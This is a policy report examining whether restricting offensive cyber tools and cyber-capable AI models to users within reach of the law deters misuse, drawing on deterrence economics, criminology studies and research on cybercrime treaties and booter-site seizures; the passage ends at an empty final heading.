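# Restricting Dangerous Cyber Tools to Users the Law Can Reach

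## What it means for a user to be within reach of the law

Some makers of hacking tools supply them only to customers whom a court could punish for misuse. Governments build similar limits into export law, and in 2026 developers of artificial intelligence began applying them to models that can find and attack flaws in software. These limits are meant to deter customers from misusing the tools and to keep the tools from people who could not be punished, but some customers may misuse them anyway, and people beyond the law's reach may still get them.

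People within reach of the law and people outside it both use Cobalt Strike, a program from the American company Fortra. Security firms run it to imitate an intruder who has already got into a client's network, which shows the client how far a real one would get. According to Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023), Fortra vets each buyer and holds it to usage restrictions and export controls. A registered testing firm in London with a licence, for example, is within reach of the law. Fortra knows its name, it has directors and a bank account, and British police can visit its office. Someone who uses a pseudonym and lives in a country whose police ignore attacks on foreigners can get much the same software by buying a "cracked" copy, an older version that criminals stole and altered to run without a licence. Nobody knows who this buyer is, and if somebody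 found out, probably nothing would happen.

In 2021, attackers used a cracked copy against Ireland's public health service and took over more than 80% of its IT system, according to Microsoft's *Inside the fight against hackers who disrupted hospitals and jeopardized lives*. In 2023, Microsoft, Fortra and a health-sector group asked a US court for permission to disrupt the servers behind such copies. They had to sue 16 "John Does" because they did not know the defendants' real names, SecurityWeek reported.

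### The tools in question

An exploit is code, or a technique, that uses a software flaw to make a system do what its owner did not allow, such as running a stranger's program. Once the software's maker learns of the flaw, it can issue a fix, and the exploit then works only on systems without the fix. A zero-day is a flaw that the maker does not yet know about, or an exploit for one. Zero-days sell for high prices because no fix exists, so even careful owners are exposed. Exploit brokers buy zero-days from the people who find them and resell them, often to governments.

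Commercial spyware packages exploits for customers who could not write their own. The best-known example is Pegasus, from the Israeli company NSO Group. Its users can intercept a phone's messages, take screenshots and copy the contact list, according to the Ninth Circuit's opinion in *WhatsApp v. NSO Group Technologies* (2021). NSO says it licenses Pegasus to government customers, who operate it themselves. FinSpy, an older product, gives similar control over a computer, including its camera and microphone.

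AI models are harder to classify, because the same model that repairs a program can help someone break into it. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes a shift from models that complete a few lines of code to models that work alone for hours or days. The harm a model can do depends on cyber uplift, which is the extra ability to carry out attacks that a person gains from the model, compared with what they could do without it. Uplift varies with the person. A model may let a beginner carry out an attack for the first time, but save an expert a week on an exploit they could have written anyway. Uplift also depends on which other models and tools the person could have used instead.

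### Six conditions

A user is legally reachable if a state that is willing to act could identify them, bring them before a court and enforce a penalty against them. Six steps must succeed, roughly in order, and the user escapes the penalty if any one of them fails.

Somebody has to detect the misuse, and detection is not automatic. Two Bahraini dissidents in Britain, Saeed Shehabi and Moosa Mohammed, allege that Bahrain infected their computers with spyware from about September 2011. They learned of it around August 2014, after activists and WikiLeaks published material about the spyware.

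Investigators then have to trace the misuse to a person, which they may be unable to do even after finding the machine involved. Microsoft located malicious Cobalt Strike servers in China, Russia and the United States but could not identify who ran them. Customer vetting helps most at this step, because a seller with good records can start from a list of names.

*To Catch a Hacker*, by Eoyang, Peters and colleagues, estimated how often computer crime led to an arrest in the United States in 2016. It compared roughly 900 arrests for computer crime with 298,728 complaints to the FBI's internet crime centre, a rate of about 0.3%. Police cleared about 18% of property crime cases. The gap is real, but the comparison is rough. Many of the complaints did not involve a break-in, and measured against the 193,700 that the paper counts as serious attempted breaches, the rate is just under 0.5%. One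 arrest can also stop a person responsible for hundreds of intrusions. The figures are ten years old, but it would take an enormous improvement to make arrest likely.

The third condition is that a court has jurisdiction over both the act and the defendant. When the defendant is a government, a lack of jurisdiction can defeat the whole case, as the spyware lawsuits below show.

A state must also be able to arrest the person, or at least seize their assets. Russia has no extradition treaty with the United States, and its constitution forbids extraditing its citizens, as Good Morning America noted when American prosecutors indicted a group of Russians in 2018. In practice, American prosecutors wait for suspects to leave Russia.

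Prosecutors in the suspect's own country could bring the case themselves, but they are often unwilling. Carnegie Endowment (2018) observed that hackers in Russia avoid victims in the former Soviet Union, and that Russian police make few arrests and often don't answer foreign requests for help. A country that will neither prosecute nor extradite such hackers is a safe haven for them.

Last, the user has to face a penalty, and custody does not guarantee one. French police detained Daniil Kasatkin, a Russian basketball player, at a Paris airport in June 2025. American prosecutors accused him of negotiating for a ransomware gang that had attacked about 900 organisations, which his lawyer denies. A Paris court ordered his extradition that October, according to Charter 97's *Moscow And Paris Exchange Frenchman Vinatier For Russian Kasatkin* (2026). But in January 2026 France sent him home in exchange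 for a French researcher whom Russia had imprisoned (Greig, *Basketball player arrested for alleged ransomware ties freed in Russia-France prisoner swap*). New Lines Magazine reported that Russian hackers count on such trades.

A seller who checks identity documents addresses one of the six conditions well and the other five hardly at all. For example, a user in a safe haven remains beyond the law's reach even if the seller has verified their name.

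### Citizenship, residence, incorporation and ownership

Nobody can check every customer against all six conditions, so suppliers and governments use stand-ins. The four common ones give conflicting results.

Citizenship is the crudest test of whether the law can reach a user. In June 2026 the US commerce secretary ordered the AI developer Anthropic to suspend access to two models for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside of the United States", as quoted in *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defence think tank RUSI. That test excludes a French engineer in San Francisco, whom the FBI could easily arrest, but allows an American living in Moscow, whom it could not.

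Where a user lives is a better guide than nationality to whether the law can reach them, at least until they move. Kasatkin held the same passport when he studied at Penn State in 2018–19, where American police could have reached him, and when he later played basketball in Moscow, where they could not.

Companies complicate this because they can incorporate outside their owners' country. Anthropic used to bar customers by region, but its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) reported that firms from barred countries, including China, had kept using its services through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. Anthropic therefore switched to restricting customers by ownership. According to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025), it now refuses any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms from barred regions.

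American export law has tried almost the same ownership threshold. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), which runs US export controls, extended its restrictions on blacklisted foreign organisations to anything they own at least 50% of, then suspended that change from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026. Unlike a threshold of "more than 50%", this one covers a joint venture split evenly between a blacklisted organisation and a partner.

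Ownership tests also address a somewhat different problem from whether the law can reach a user. A Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore has directors and assets there, so a Singaporean court can punish it. Anthropic worried that Chinese law could compel the parent company to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. This concern is about who gives the subsidiary orders, and punishing the subsidiary may not affect the people who gave them.

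### When the customer is a government

Much commercial spyware goes to states, which are immune from most lawsuits in other countries' courts, but the companies that supply it generally are not. In 2019, the messaging service WhatsApp sued the spyware maker NSO, alleging that NSO had sent malicious code to about 1,400 users. NSO argued that it had acted for foreign governments and shared their immunity. The Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, rejected this argument, holding that a private company gets no immunity at all if it falls outside the definition of a "foreign state" in the US immunity statute. That definition does include companies in which a state owns most of the shares, so a spyware maker could become harder to sue by selling 51% of itself to its own government.

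Whether victims can sue a government that spied on them depends on where they live. An American citizen in Maryland, using the pseudonym Kidane, alleged that Ethiopia had infected his computer with FinSpy through an email attachment. In 2017 a federal appeals court in Washington threw the case out. Its opinion, in FindLaw's *Doe v. The Federal Democratic Republic of Ethiopia*, applied a rule that "the entire tort" must occur in the United States. The case did not meet that rule because Ethiopia's agents had formed their intent abroad and sent the software from there.

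Shehabi and Mohammed also alleged that their computers were hacked with FinSpy from abroad, and they won the same point in London in July 2026. In *The Kingdom of Bahrain (Appellant) v Shehabi and another (Respondents)* (2026), the UK Supreme Court held by three to two that hacking a computer in Britain is an act in Britain wherever the hacker is. The majority compared it to setting off an explosion with a drone flown from overseas. Lord Leggatt dissented because he thought this confused acts with their effects. In his view, an agent typing in Bahrain acts in Bahrain. The court decided on assumed facts, so the claimants have yet to prove that Bahrain hacked them.

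Proving the case may be the harder part. Anstis, Krapiva and Pundyk (2026), in *U.K. Supreme Court Opens Door for Spyware Victims to Sue Foreign States*, expect attribution and causation to be the main issues in the trials that follow. They also describe the one British claimant who has won outright, the Saudi dissident Ghanem Al-Masarir. A court awarded him more than £2.5 million against Saudi Arabia, which had stopped defending the case, but the award penalizes Saudi Arabia only if he can collect it.

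### Two ways to work and two ways to fail

Restricting a tool to users the law can reach could reduce harm by deterring people who would otherwise misuse it. The employee with a grudge at the London testing firm has Cobalt Strike on a laptop but doesn't attack the hospital, because prison is a real possibility. The next section calculates how likely punishment has to be to deter someone.

Restricting access could also work through exclusion, by keeping the tool from people who would misuse it, whether or not they fear prosecution. Deterrence only acts on approved users, and all six conditions must hold for them. Exclusion requires working access controls but no courts, so it is the only one of the two that can affect a ransomware crew in a safe haven. Deterrence does support exclusion in one way, since approved users who fear prosecution have a reason not to pass the tool along.

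Leakage happens when the tool is passed along anyway or stolen. Cobalt Strike leaked badly, but leakage need not be permanent. Fortra reported that the number of unauthorised copies it observed fell by 80% over two years of takedowns. In one week of June 2024, police and their partners flagged 690 internet addresses and got 593 taken down, according to Fortra's *Europol Coordinates Global Action Against Criminal Abuse of Cobalt Strike* (2024). The takedowns targeted servers, so nobody had to identify or arrest the people behind them.

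The 80% figure is the seller's count of its own product, though, and a criminal who switched to a different program would improve it just as much as one who gave up. The other program would be a substitute, an unrestricted tool that gives an excluded person some or all of the same help. For AI, the obvious candidates are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's knowledge. When OpenAI launched its access scheme, it said it expected many cyber-capable models soon, including open-weight ones.

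### The case for restriction and the case against

Supporters point out that a request often doesn't reveal its purpose. A defender might type "Find vulnerabilities in my code", and so might a thief with somebody else's code. A supplier that judges only the request has to refuse both or help both. If it knows who is asking, it can give defenders the full tool with less obstruction, monitor their use and cut off their access, and it has the name of anyone who abuses the tool. RUSI grants that vetting experts and controlling the environment in which they work are reasonable grounds for tiered access. Supporters can accept that the restrictions are imperfect, because a head start for defenders is worth having if they use it to fix flaws before attackers get equivalent help.

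The objection is that the restriction selects users by the wrong property. State hackers and criminals in safe havens are the people least likely to pass a check and the most able to steal, rent or build an alternative, while the burden falls on honest users with the wrong passport or no lawyer. RUSI's own complaint is mostly about who sets the access tiers, on what published criteria, and what recourse excluded users have. It also warns that cutting off allied countries drives them towards open-weight models, many of them Chinese, and that the focus on frontier systems takes attention away from routine measures such as proper authentication and resistance to phishing. If the alternatives are good enough, the restriction could weaken defenders without hindering attackers.

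### When a restriction is security theatre

The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Beyond Security Theater* (2009), defines security theatre as measures that make people feel more secure without improving their security. One of his examples is the photo-ID check in an office lobby, which is close enough to the subject of this report to be a concern. He adds that a measure achieves nothing if attackers merely change targets or tactics, which criminologists call displacement.

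A measure can reassure people without making them safer, or the reverse, so neither effect is evidence of the other. Schneier (2007) accepts in *In Praise of Security Theater* that security theatre can be useful, for instance against lawsuits, because juries respond to feelings. An AI developer might likewise find identity checks worth having for its legal defence alone. That would explain why the checks exist, but it wouldn't show whether they reduce harm.

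Calling a restriction theatre would require evidence that approved users misuse the tool as often as they would with no threat of punishment, and that excluded attackers do as much harm as they would with open access, because they have a leaked copy or an equally good substitute. Both comparisons are with a world in which anyone could have the tool, not with the year before the restriction began, because attacks can rise under a working restriction if they would otherwise have risen faster.

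A single leak, or a single hacker in a safe haven with a good open-weight model, is far from enough to show that restricting a tool has no real effect. The useful measurements are how long the tool takes to leak, how much worse the substitutes are, and what attackers do in the meantime. A restriction that delays a ransomware gang by three weeks does real good if hospitals install the fix within two weeks, but very little if they take a year.

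## How the risk of punishment affects a decision to offend

Most research on deterrence starts from a model by the economist Gary Becker. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, a paper that first appeared in 1968, assumed that people break the law when they expect to do better out of it than they would by spending their time on something else. Offenders in this model have the same basic motives as everyone else but face different costs and benefits. In its simplest form, a person offends when

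G > p × L

where G is the gain from the offence over the best honest alternative, p is the chance of punishment, and L is the loss that punishment would cause, converted into money. L covers more than fines. Becker counted the earnings that a prisoner gives up and the value they put on their freedom, so a year in prison costs a well-paid security engineer more than it costs someone on a low wage.

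This version assumes that people care only about the average outcome. Becker's own formula for the value of an offence, pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y), allows for their attitude to risk. Here p is the chance of punishment, Y is the income from the offence, f is the punishment in money terms, and U measures how much the person values each sum. A given percentage increase in the penalty deters cautious people more than the same percentage increase in the chance of punishment, while the reverse is true of people who enjoy risk.

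### Multiplying the chain

The chance of punishment is the product of the chances of completing each step between the offence and the penalty. The previous section's six conditions for reaching a user are such steps. To keep the arithmetic short, we can assume that a court certainly has jurisdiction, that "custody" includes finding a state willing to make the arrest, and that "conviction" includes serving the sentence. That leaves four chances, each conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded.

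All the numbers in this example are illustrative. A user of a restricted tool could make $50,000 by attacking a company, and punishment would cost them $500,000. The chance that somebody detects the attack is 0.5, and the chance that investigators then trace it to the user is 0.4. If the user lives in a country that cooperates, the chance of custody is 0.9 and the chance of conviction is 0.8. Multiplying these four probabilities gives a 14.4% chance of punishment and an expected cost of $72,000, which is more than the $50,000 the user could make.

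In a safe haven, where the chance of custody is 0.02, the same person's chance of punishment falls to 0.32% and the expected cost to $1,600, so the attack looks well worth the risk.

The supplier could respond by checking every customer's identity. Suppose, generously, that this makes tracing certain:

| User | Detection | Tracing | Custody | Conviction | Chance of punishment | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
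| Cooperating country, identity unchecked | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 14.4% | $72,000 |
| Cooperating country, identity checked | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 36% | $180,000 |
| Safe haven, identity unchecked | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.8 | 0.32% | $1,600 |
| Safe haven, identity checked | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.02 | 0.8 | 0.8% | $4,000 |

The check multiplies the expected cost by 2.5 in both countries. This adds $108,000 in the cooperating country, enough to outweigh some much more tempting offers, but only $2,400 in the safe haven.

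### Why a longer sentence does not help

A government that cannot arrest people in a safe haven would struggle to compensate with heavier penalties. To deter the $50,000 attack at a 0.32% chance of punishment, the penalty would have to cost the offender more than $15.6 million, which is about 31 times the original figure and more than most people have to lose.

Prison terms can't easily make up the difference either, because most people care less about distant years than about the next one. Suppose an offender gives each year 90% of the weight of the year before. A ten-year sentence then feels about 6.5 times as bad as a one-year sentence. A twenty-year sentence feels about 8.8 times as bad, only 35% worse than ten years, and even an endless sentence would feel at most ten times as bad. Durlauf and Nagin (2009), in *The Deterrent Effect of Imprisonment*, use such discounting to explain why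 long sentences might deter so little, especially among impulsive people.

Improving the other steps also has a limited effect. Even if detection, tracing and conviction were certain, a hacker in the safe haven would face only a 2% chance of punishment, because the chance of custody there is 2%. The expected cost would be $10,000, well below the gain. The hacker can also lower the chance of custody by not leaving the country, so a heavier penalty might deter travel abroad more than hacking.

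### What criminologists have found

Becker's model implies that if offenders are neutral about risk, a government can save money by catching fewer of them and punishing those it catches more harshly. The evidence gives this approach little support.

The criminologist Daniel Nagin has reviewed the evidence on deterrence several times. In *Deterrence*, he picks out five studies of imprisonment that he finds convincing, and three of them found no deterrent effect from a heavier penalty. One of the three, by Lee and McCrary, used individual crime records from Florida, where people move from juvenile to adult courts at 18 and face much harsher punishment. If harsher punishment deterred them, offending should have dropped at 18, but the drop was tiny and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

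California's "three strikes" law, which required at least 25 years in prison for a third serious offence, did have an effect. Helland and Tabarrok compared people who had two strikes with people who were tried for a second strike but convicted of an offence that didn't count as one. The groups were similar in age, race and time already served. Police arrested the people with two strikes about 20% less often, which Helland and Tabarrok attributed to the threat of a third. Durlauf and Nagin find the study persuasive, but acknowledge that better defence lawyers might explain part of the gap. Even if the threat explains all of it, a 20% reduction is small for a threat of 25 years in prison, and Helland and Tabarrok calculated that the extra imprisonment probably cost far more than the crime it prevented.

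Short jail sentences can deter better than long ones if they are nearly certain. Weisburd, Einat and Kowalski ran a randomised trial on people who had not paid court-ordered fines, and found that the threat of imminent jail, even for a brief stay, was a powerful incentive to pay. Nagin concludes that most of a sentence's deterrent effect comes from its first part, and that lengthening an already long sentence adds little.

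Studies of policing have found larger and more consistent effects. In a randomised experiment, Sherman and Weisburd roughly doubled patrols at some crime hot spots and left others alone. Calls about crime fell by 6% to 13%. Klick and Tabarrok found that crime in Washington fell during terror alerts, which put more police on the streets for reasons unrelated to ordinary crime. Across the studies that Durlauf and Nagin reviewed, 10% more police typically meant about 3% less crime.

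Lawyers and economists have said for two centuries that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity. Nagin narrows this to the certainty of apprehension, because almost all the evidence concerns the chance of arrest rather than what happens afterwards. The US National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016) adds that no evidence shows a higher chance of conviction or imprisonment deters more. But Durlauf and Nagin found little research on those steps, and the studies from the 1970s had serious flaws. The lack of evidence therefore doesn't show that conviction is irrelevant, and a person who knew that every arrest ended in release would have little to fear from a court.

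### How well this carries over to software

The findings on policing apply only partly to hacking tools. Nagin thinks police deter mainly as sentinels, as when a robber sees a patrol car outside a shop and doesn't go in. He found only limited evidence that catching people after a crime deters others, and he doubts that better investigations raise the risk of arrest much. Tracing an intrusion weeks later is more like investigating a robbery than parking a patrol car outside the shop. The closest equivalent to the patrol car may be monitoring that users know about. For example, the supplier could show users a notice that it logs each session under their name.

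A Danish study comes closer to testing the value of traceability. *The Effects of DNA Databases on the Deterrence and Detection of Offenders* (Anker, Doleac and Landersø, 2021) found that adding people to a DNA database reduced their reoffending over the next year by up to 42%. A 2005 reform had raised the share of people charged with a crime whose DNA was added to the database from 4% to almost 40% within months. The study used almost 67,000 charges to compare men aged 18 to 30 who were charged before and after the reform.

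A database helps police catch more offenders, which can hide a fall in crime. Because laboratory results took weeks, the database could not have helped to solve cases in which police brought charges within three weeks of the offence. The researchers looked at those cases separately, since any fall in them had to come from deterrence. They estimated that a 1% rise in the probability of detection reduced crime by about 2.7% over three years. A supplier that starts monitoring its customers may likewise find more misuse just as misuse is falling.

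Checking a customer's identity is a bit like registering an offender's DNA, since both can link a name to evidence that might otherwise identify no one. The Danish result is therefore encouraging for restricting tools to verified professionals in countries that prosecute. The effect was also larger for people on their first charge, who resemble professionals with clean records more than habitual criminals do. Applying the 2.7 figure directly would be a mistake, though, because customers of a security company differ from young Danish men with a criminal charge, and the estimate comes from modest changes in detection.

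The study also can't show what tracing achieves in a safe haven. Danish police can usually arrest a Danish resident once they know who it is, and most research on apprehension likewise treats identifying someone and arresting them as a single event. Hackers in safe havens can be identified without being arrested. Finding out whether naming them changes their behaviour requires research on cybercrime itself, which the next section covers.

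### Does certainty really matter more?

In *Certainty, Severity, and their Relative Deterrent Effects*, Silvia Mendes (2004) argued that the certainty of punishment may appear to deter crime more than its severity because of how researchers build their equations. Many older studies explained the crime rate (offences divided by population) using the arrest rate (arrests divided by offences). The number of offences appears in both, so if the police in one state record too many offences, its crime rate goes up and its arrest rate goes down. This makes arrests appear to deter crime even if they have no effect.

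Mendes tested this with data on robbery and burglary in about 30 American states in 1970. In the usual equation for robbery, a 1% higher arrest rate was associated with 1.87% less crime, and 1% more time served with only 0.68% less. When she replaced the ratios with separate counts of arrests, convictions and offences, arrests and convictions no longer had an effect on either crime, but time served still did. She still argued for giving certainty and severity equal weight, rather than favouring long sentences, because potential offenders combine them into a single expected penalty.

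The criticism of the ratios is sound, and Durlauf and Nagin make a similar point about errors in crime counts. But the reworked equation uses the number of offences to help explain the number of offences per person, and it covers so few states that it is weak evidence that arrests don't matter. The newer evidence that the certainty of punishment matters also comes from sudden changes in policing, randomised patrols and the Danish reform, none of which depends on the ratios that Mendes criticised.

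Even if she is right, safe havens remain a problem. The worked example already gives certainty and severity equal weight, and the penalty would still have to be 31 times as heavy to make up for the missing arrests.

### The risk that people perceive

People can only respond to the risk they believe they face, so deterrence can be stronger or weaker than the actual risk would suggest. Durlauf and Nagin report that most people overestimate the risk of punishment, which helps explain why even weak enforcement deters some people. But offenders who avoid punishment tend to lower their estimates, so a hacker may fear the FBI much less after fifty intrusions than after one.

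In *Perceptual Deterrence* (2024), the social psychologist Tom Tyler reviews studies that ask people how likely they think punishment is and compare the answers with their behaviour. He concludes that the perceived likelihood of punishment has a real but usually weak effect on behaviour. In one study of drug laws, differences in perceived risk explained about 5% of the variation in drug use. He also describes a publicised crackdown on drunk driving that reduced offending until drivers realised that the risk of punishment was still low.

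Researchers disagree about how much a low risk of punishment deters people. Tyler cites a suggestion that risks below roughly 30% have little or no effect. Durlauf and Nagin draw on experiments in which people exaggerate small probabilities, which would make the first few percentage points of risk especially effective as a deterrent. In the worked example, an identity check raises the chance of arrest in the cooperating country from 18% to 45%. If the 30% threshold is right, the threat of arrest becomes effective only with the check, but if people exaggerate small risks, it already had some effect without one. On either view, the check is unlikely to deter many people in the safe haven, where it raises the chance of arrest from 0.4% to 1%.

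A more basic objection is that perceptions may have little to do with actual enforcement. *Arrested Development* (Pickett and Roche, 2016) cites several studies that looked for a link between the true and perceived risk of punishment and found none, and it criticises Nagin's reviews for dismissing those results. If Pickett and Roche are right, a supplier could get much better at tracing misuse without deterring anyone, because users wouldn't notice. Identity checks have an advantage here, because users who upload a passport know they are being checked. The supplier could reinforce this by telling users what it logs and publicising cases in which it caught someone, although the drunk-driving example suggests that the effect of publicity fades when enforcement doesn't match it.

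### Having something to lose

Even without a conviction, friends may disown someone who is arrested, and employers may fire them. Nagin suggests that these informal penalties can far exceed the formal one. They also seem to depend more on the arrest itself than on the length of any sentence, which may be one reason the certainty of punishment appears to matter so much.

How much a person loses by being punished depends on what they already have. After an experiment in Minneapolis found that arresting people for domestic violence reduced repeat offences, researchers repeated it in five other cities, and arrest reduced repeat offences in only two. A later analysis, which Durlauf and Nagin describe, found that arrest seemed to deter people of higher social status and to make those of lower status more violent. *Criminal Deterrence* (Chalfin and McCrary, 2017) reports considerable evidence that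 crime also responds to attractive legal work, and far less evidence that it responds to harsher sentences.

Penetration testers have a lot to lose from a credible accusation of misuse, because their clients let them into private networks and few would do so again. Suppose that exposure would cost a tester a further $300,000 in lost work. The tester would lose that work if the misuse were detected and traced, even if no court were involved. The chance of both is 50% if the supplier has checked the tester's identity, which adds $150,000 to the expected cost of misuse. The supplier can also cut off access within hours, a quick and fairly certain penalty of the kind that got people to pay outstanding fines.

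A user known only by a pseudonym can abandon it and start again under another. A criminal in a safe haven who has been named in an indictment has already suffered much of the reputational damage, and another attack may add little to it.

Tyler argues that people obey rules more because they believe the authority has a right to make them than because they fear punishment, and that this belief depends largely on fair procedures. His argument suggests that users would cooperate more willingly with a supplier that explains its decisions and hears appeals. The unpublished criteria and lack of recourse that RUSI complains about may therefore harm security as well as fairness.

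### People the model fits badly

Some potential attackers face very different incentives from those in the example. A military hacker who breaks into a foreign ministry on orders is paid a salary to do it and works for the state best placed to make an arrest. Refusing the order might be riskier than obeying it. Becker's inequality still formally applies, but a foreign court can barely change either side of it. Against such attackers, an identity check helps only if it leads the supplier to refuse the sale.

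The threat of punishment may not deter ideologically motivated attackers, who may accept punishment for the sake of their cause. Tyler reviewed the research on terrorism, which he admits is not well developed, and concluded that weighing gains against losses is usually not central to terrorism and that traditional deterrence does little to end it. He thinks deterrence works better on crimes committed for money than on crimes that express anger. By that reasoning, a verified professional tempted by a bribe is easier to deter than a verified colleague who wants revenge on an employer.

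People who believe that nobody can identify them see almost no chance of being punished, whatever the real chance is, so longer sentences and better forensic laboratories don't affect their decision. Many of them may be wrong about the risk. If a supplier lets customers sign up under a pseudonym, its payment records might still help police find one of them, and an arrest would stop that person's attacks for a while. But it would come too late to deter the first attack, which the person might never have attempted under their own name.

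## What law enforcement has done to rates of cybercrime

Much of the research on whether law enforcement reduces cybercrime looks at denial-of-service attacks, in which an attacker floods a website or home connection with so much traffic that it stops working. These attacks are crude and usually less harmful than a ransomware attack on a hospital, but they are so common that researchers can count them week by week, including those that no victim reports.

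### An international treaty

The Convention on Cybercrime is the closest thing to a test of how legal reach affects cybercrime. European countries, the United States, Canada and Japan began signing the treaty in November 2001. It provides for extradition and for members to help with one another's investigations, so joining should make it easier for a country to find and punish hackers in other member countries.

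*Cybercrime Deterrence and International Legislation* (Hui, Kim and Wang, 2017) studied attacks in 106 countries on 177 days between 2004 and 2008. Twenty-three of those countries brought the treaty into force, at different times, so the study could compare how attacks changed when a country joined with how they changed in countries that had not joined. It adjusted for differences such as wealth, internet use and domestic cybercrime laws.

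Countries that enforced the treaty had at least 11.8% fewer denial-of-service attacks than would otherwise be expected. But the 12 that had joined with reservations, refusing to be bound by particular provisions, saw no fall. Countries that joined without reservations saw a fall of up to 68.7%, according to a summary by HKUST, the Hong Kong university where Hui works. Refusing to preserve stored computer data for other countries was associated with more attacks. Without that data, investigators abroad may be unable to trace an attack.

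The fall took time to appear. Estimates by Hui and colleagues imply that countries enforcing the treaty had about 28% more attacks than expected in 2004, no clear difference in 2005, about 22% fewer in 2006 and 2007, and 34% fewer in 2008. Police may have needed time to start using the treaty, or hackers to notice it. The 2004 figure also depends on the treaty's earliest members, which may have been unusual in other ways.

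Some of the attacks moved to countries outside the treaty, especially those whose networks had many connections to member countries. The 11.8% figure therefore overstates the benefit, because attacks were rising in the comparison countries. The researchers think the deterrent effect on cybercrime is ambiguous at best without worldwide enforcement.

### Victims or attackers?

Hui and colleagues measured the number of internet addresses under attack in a country, relative to the number of computers it had online. The attackers had forged the source addresses on their traffic, so the data don't show where they lived.

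A fall in victims in the treaty's member countries could mean that people living there stopped attacking, or that attackers everywhere started avoiding victims there. A supplier of restricted tools that prefers customers in London to customers in a safe haven assumes that people behave better where the police can reach them. If the treaty only led attackers to choose different victims, the fall doesn't support that assumption.

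The two explanations overlap if many attackers choose local victims. *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks* (Moneva and Leukfeldt, 2023) reports that, in one attack service's records, 731 of 1,521 attacks on Dutch targets (48%) came from the Netherlands. If that share is typical, people living in member countries could account for much of the fall, but it comes from a single service.

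*Cyber Attacks* (Wang and Kim, 2009), an earlier paper by two of the treaty researchers, used reports of attacks from 62 countries between 2003 and 2007. It found that signing the Convention was associated with about 16% to 25% fewer attacks from the signing country. This finding is more relevant to a supplier because it concerns where attacks come from, but two problems weaken the evidence. The reports identify the computer that sent the attack, which a hacker in another country may have hijacked. The study also measured each country's share of all attacks, which could fall merely because attacks from elsewhere had increased.

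Signing the treaty seemed to matter while ratifying it did not, even though ratification is what binds a country. Wang and Kim attribute this to the small number of countries that had ratified and the overlap between their measures. Countries that signed early may also have taken cybercrime more seriously in other ways. The paper cites Png and colleagues, who found that enforcement within a country had no significant effect on attacks from it, while enforcement in the United States was associated with substantially more attacks from other countries.

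Some hackers think about jurisdiction. Hui and colleagues collected posts from a hacking forum, mostly from 2008 to 2011, in which users compared national laws and recommended routing traffic through countries that don't cooperate with each other. One user in Eastern Europe was considering extortion because cybercrime laws there were "very lax". Another put the chance that police would come for a hacker at 10–20% in the United States and 40–50% in Europe, far above the arrest rate of roughly 0.3% that Eoyang, Peters and colleagues estimated. Others thought nobody ever got caught. The researchers chose these posts as illustrations, so we can't tell from them how common each view was.

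### Seizing attack-for-hire sites

People can launch denial-of-service attacks without knowing how by paying a "booter", a website that carries out attacks for its customers, typically for $10 to $20 a month. Booters are almost the opposite of a restricted tool, since they sell to anyone. When police seize one, all its customers lose access at once, including those the law can't reach. Seizures are therefore a useful test of what cutting off access does to attack rates when substitutes are easy to find.

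Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, studied the most extensive operation against booters up to that time. On 14 December 2022, the FBI seized 49 domains, or web addresses, belonging to 48 booters. This took down about half of the booters then operating. American prosecutors charged six people, and British police arrested an 18-year-old. In May 2023, the American authorities seized another 13 domains belonging to 11 booters, nine of which had come back after the December seizures.

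Many operators recovered quickly. Of the 48 booters seized in December, 25 returned, half of them within 19 hours. Most of those that returned in December kept the old name and changed only the ending of the address, as in a move from ".com" to ".net". All 11 booters seized in May returned, typically within two days.

The booter sites that returned after the December seizures attracted 80% to 90% fewer visits than the originals had. Denial-of-service attacks fell by 20% to 40% worldwide, most clearly in the type that booters usually sell, but returned to their earlier level within about six weeks. The May seizures had no clear effect on the number of attacks.

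Vu and colleagues treat the December fall in attacks as an upper limit on what the seizures achieved, because attacks often dip around Christmas. Two of the four datasets also showed a significant dip in December 2021, when there was no comparable operation. If attacks had stayed 20% to 40% lower for the full six weeks, the operation would have prevented about 2% to 5% of a year's attacks.

The number of attacks recovered while the returning sites remained quiet, so their customers must have gone elsewhere or been replaced by new ones. The two largest booters, which accounted for over half of booters' reported attacks, survived both rounds of seizures but didn't grow much faster than before. *Taking Down Booters*, a post on the Cambridge security research blog Light Blue Touchpaper, attributes the recovery to "a scattering of smaller services". Seizing a booter evidently does little lasting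 good if somebody can set up another one cheaply.

### Two views of an earlier operation

On 19 December 2018, the FBI seized 15 booter domains and announced three arrests. Two groups of researchers measured the results and came to different conclusions.

In *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019), Kopp, Santanna and colleagues bought attacks on their own equipment to learn what booter traffic looked like, then searched for similar traffic at two internet providers and an exchange where networks connect. Booters commonly send small requests to other people's servers, forging the victim's address as the sender, so that the servers send much larger replies to the victim. After the seizures, these requests fell sharply. At the exchange, one common type dropped to 22.5% of its previous daily average over the next 30 days.

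Kopp and colleagues found no significant fall in the traffic reaching victims or in the number of systems under attack after booters were seized. One seized booter was popular again within three days, at a domain that had been registered six months earlier and left unused. Its customers could still log in with their old accounts.

By contrast, Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *Booting the Booters*, estimated that attacks fell by about a third for at least 10 weeks. They used decoy servers, which recorded each attempt to attack someone through them. Their records covered several years, so they could allow for seasonal changes, whereas Kopp and colleagues compared only the 30 or 40 days on either side of the seizures.

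The groups also counted attacks differently. To avoid false alarms, Kopp and colleagues counted a system as under attack only if it received more than one gigabit per second from more than 10 servers, while the decoys recorded attacks of any size. A fall in small attacks could therefore appear in the decoy data but not in Kopp and colleagues' data.

Collier and colleagues looked for periods when attacks dropped below the expected level and then matched them to events in the news. With so many police operations and court cases to choose from, some matches may be coincidences. Vu and colleagues estimate that attacks took about six weeks to recover after the 2018 seizures, so researchers who agree that attacks fell still disagree about how long the drop lasted.

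### Arrests, sentences and closures

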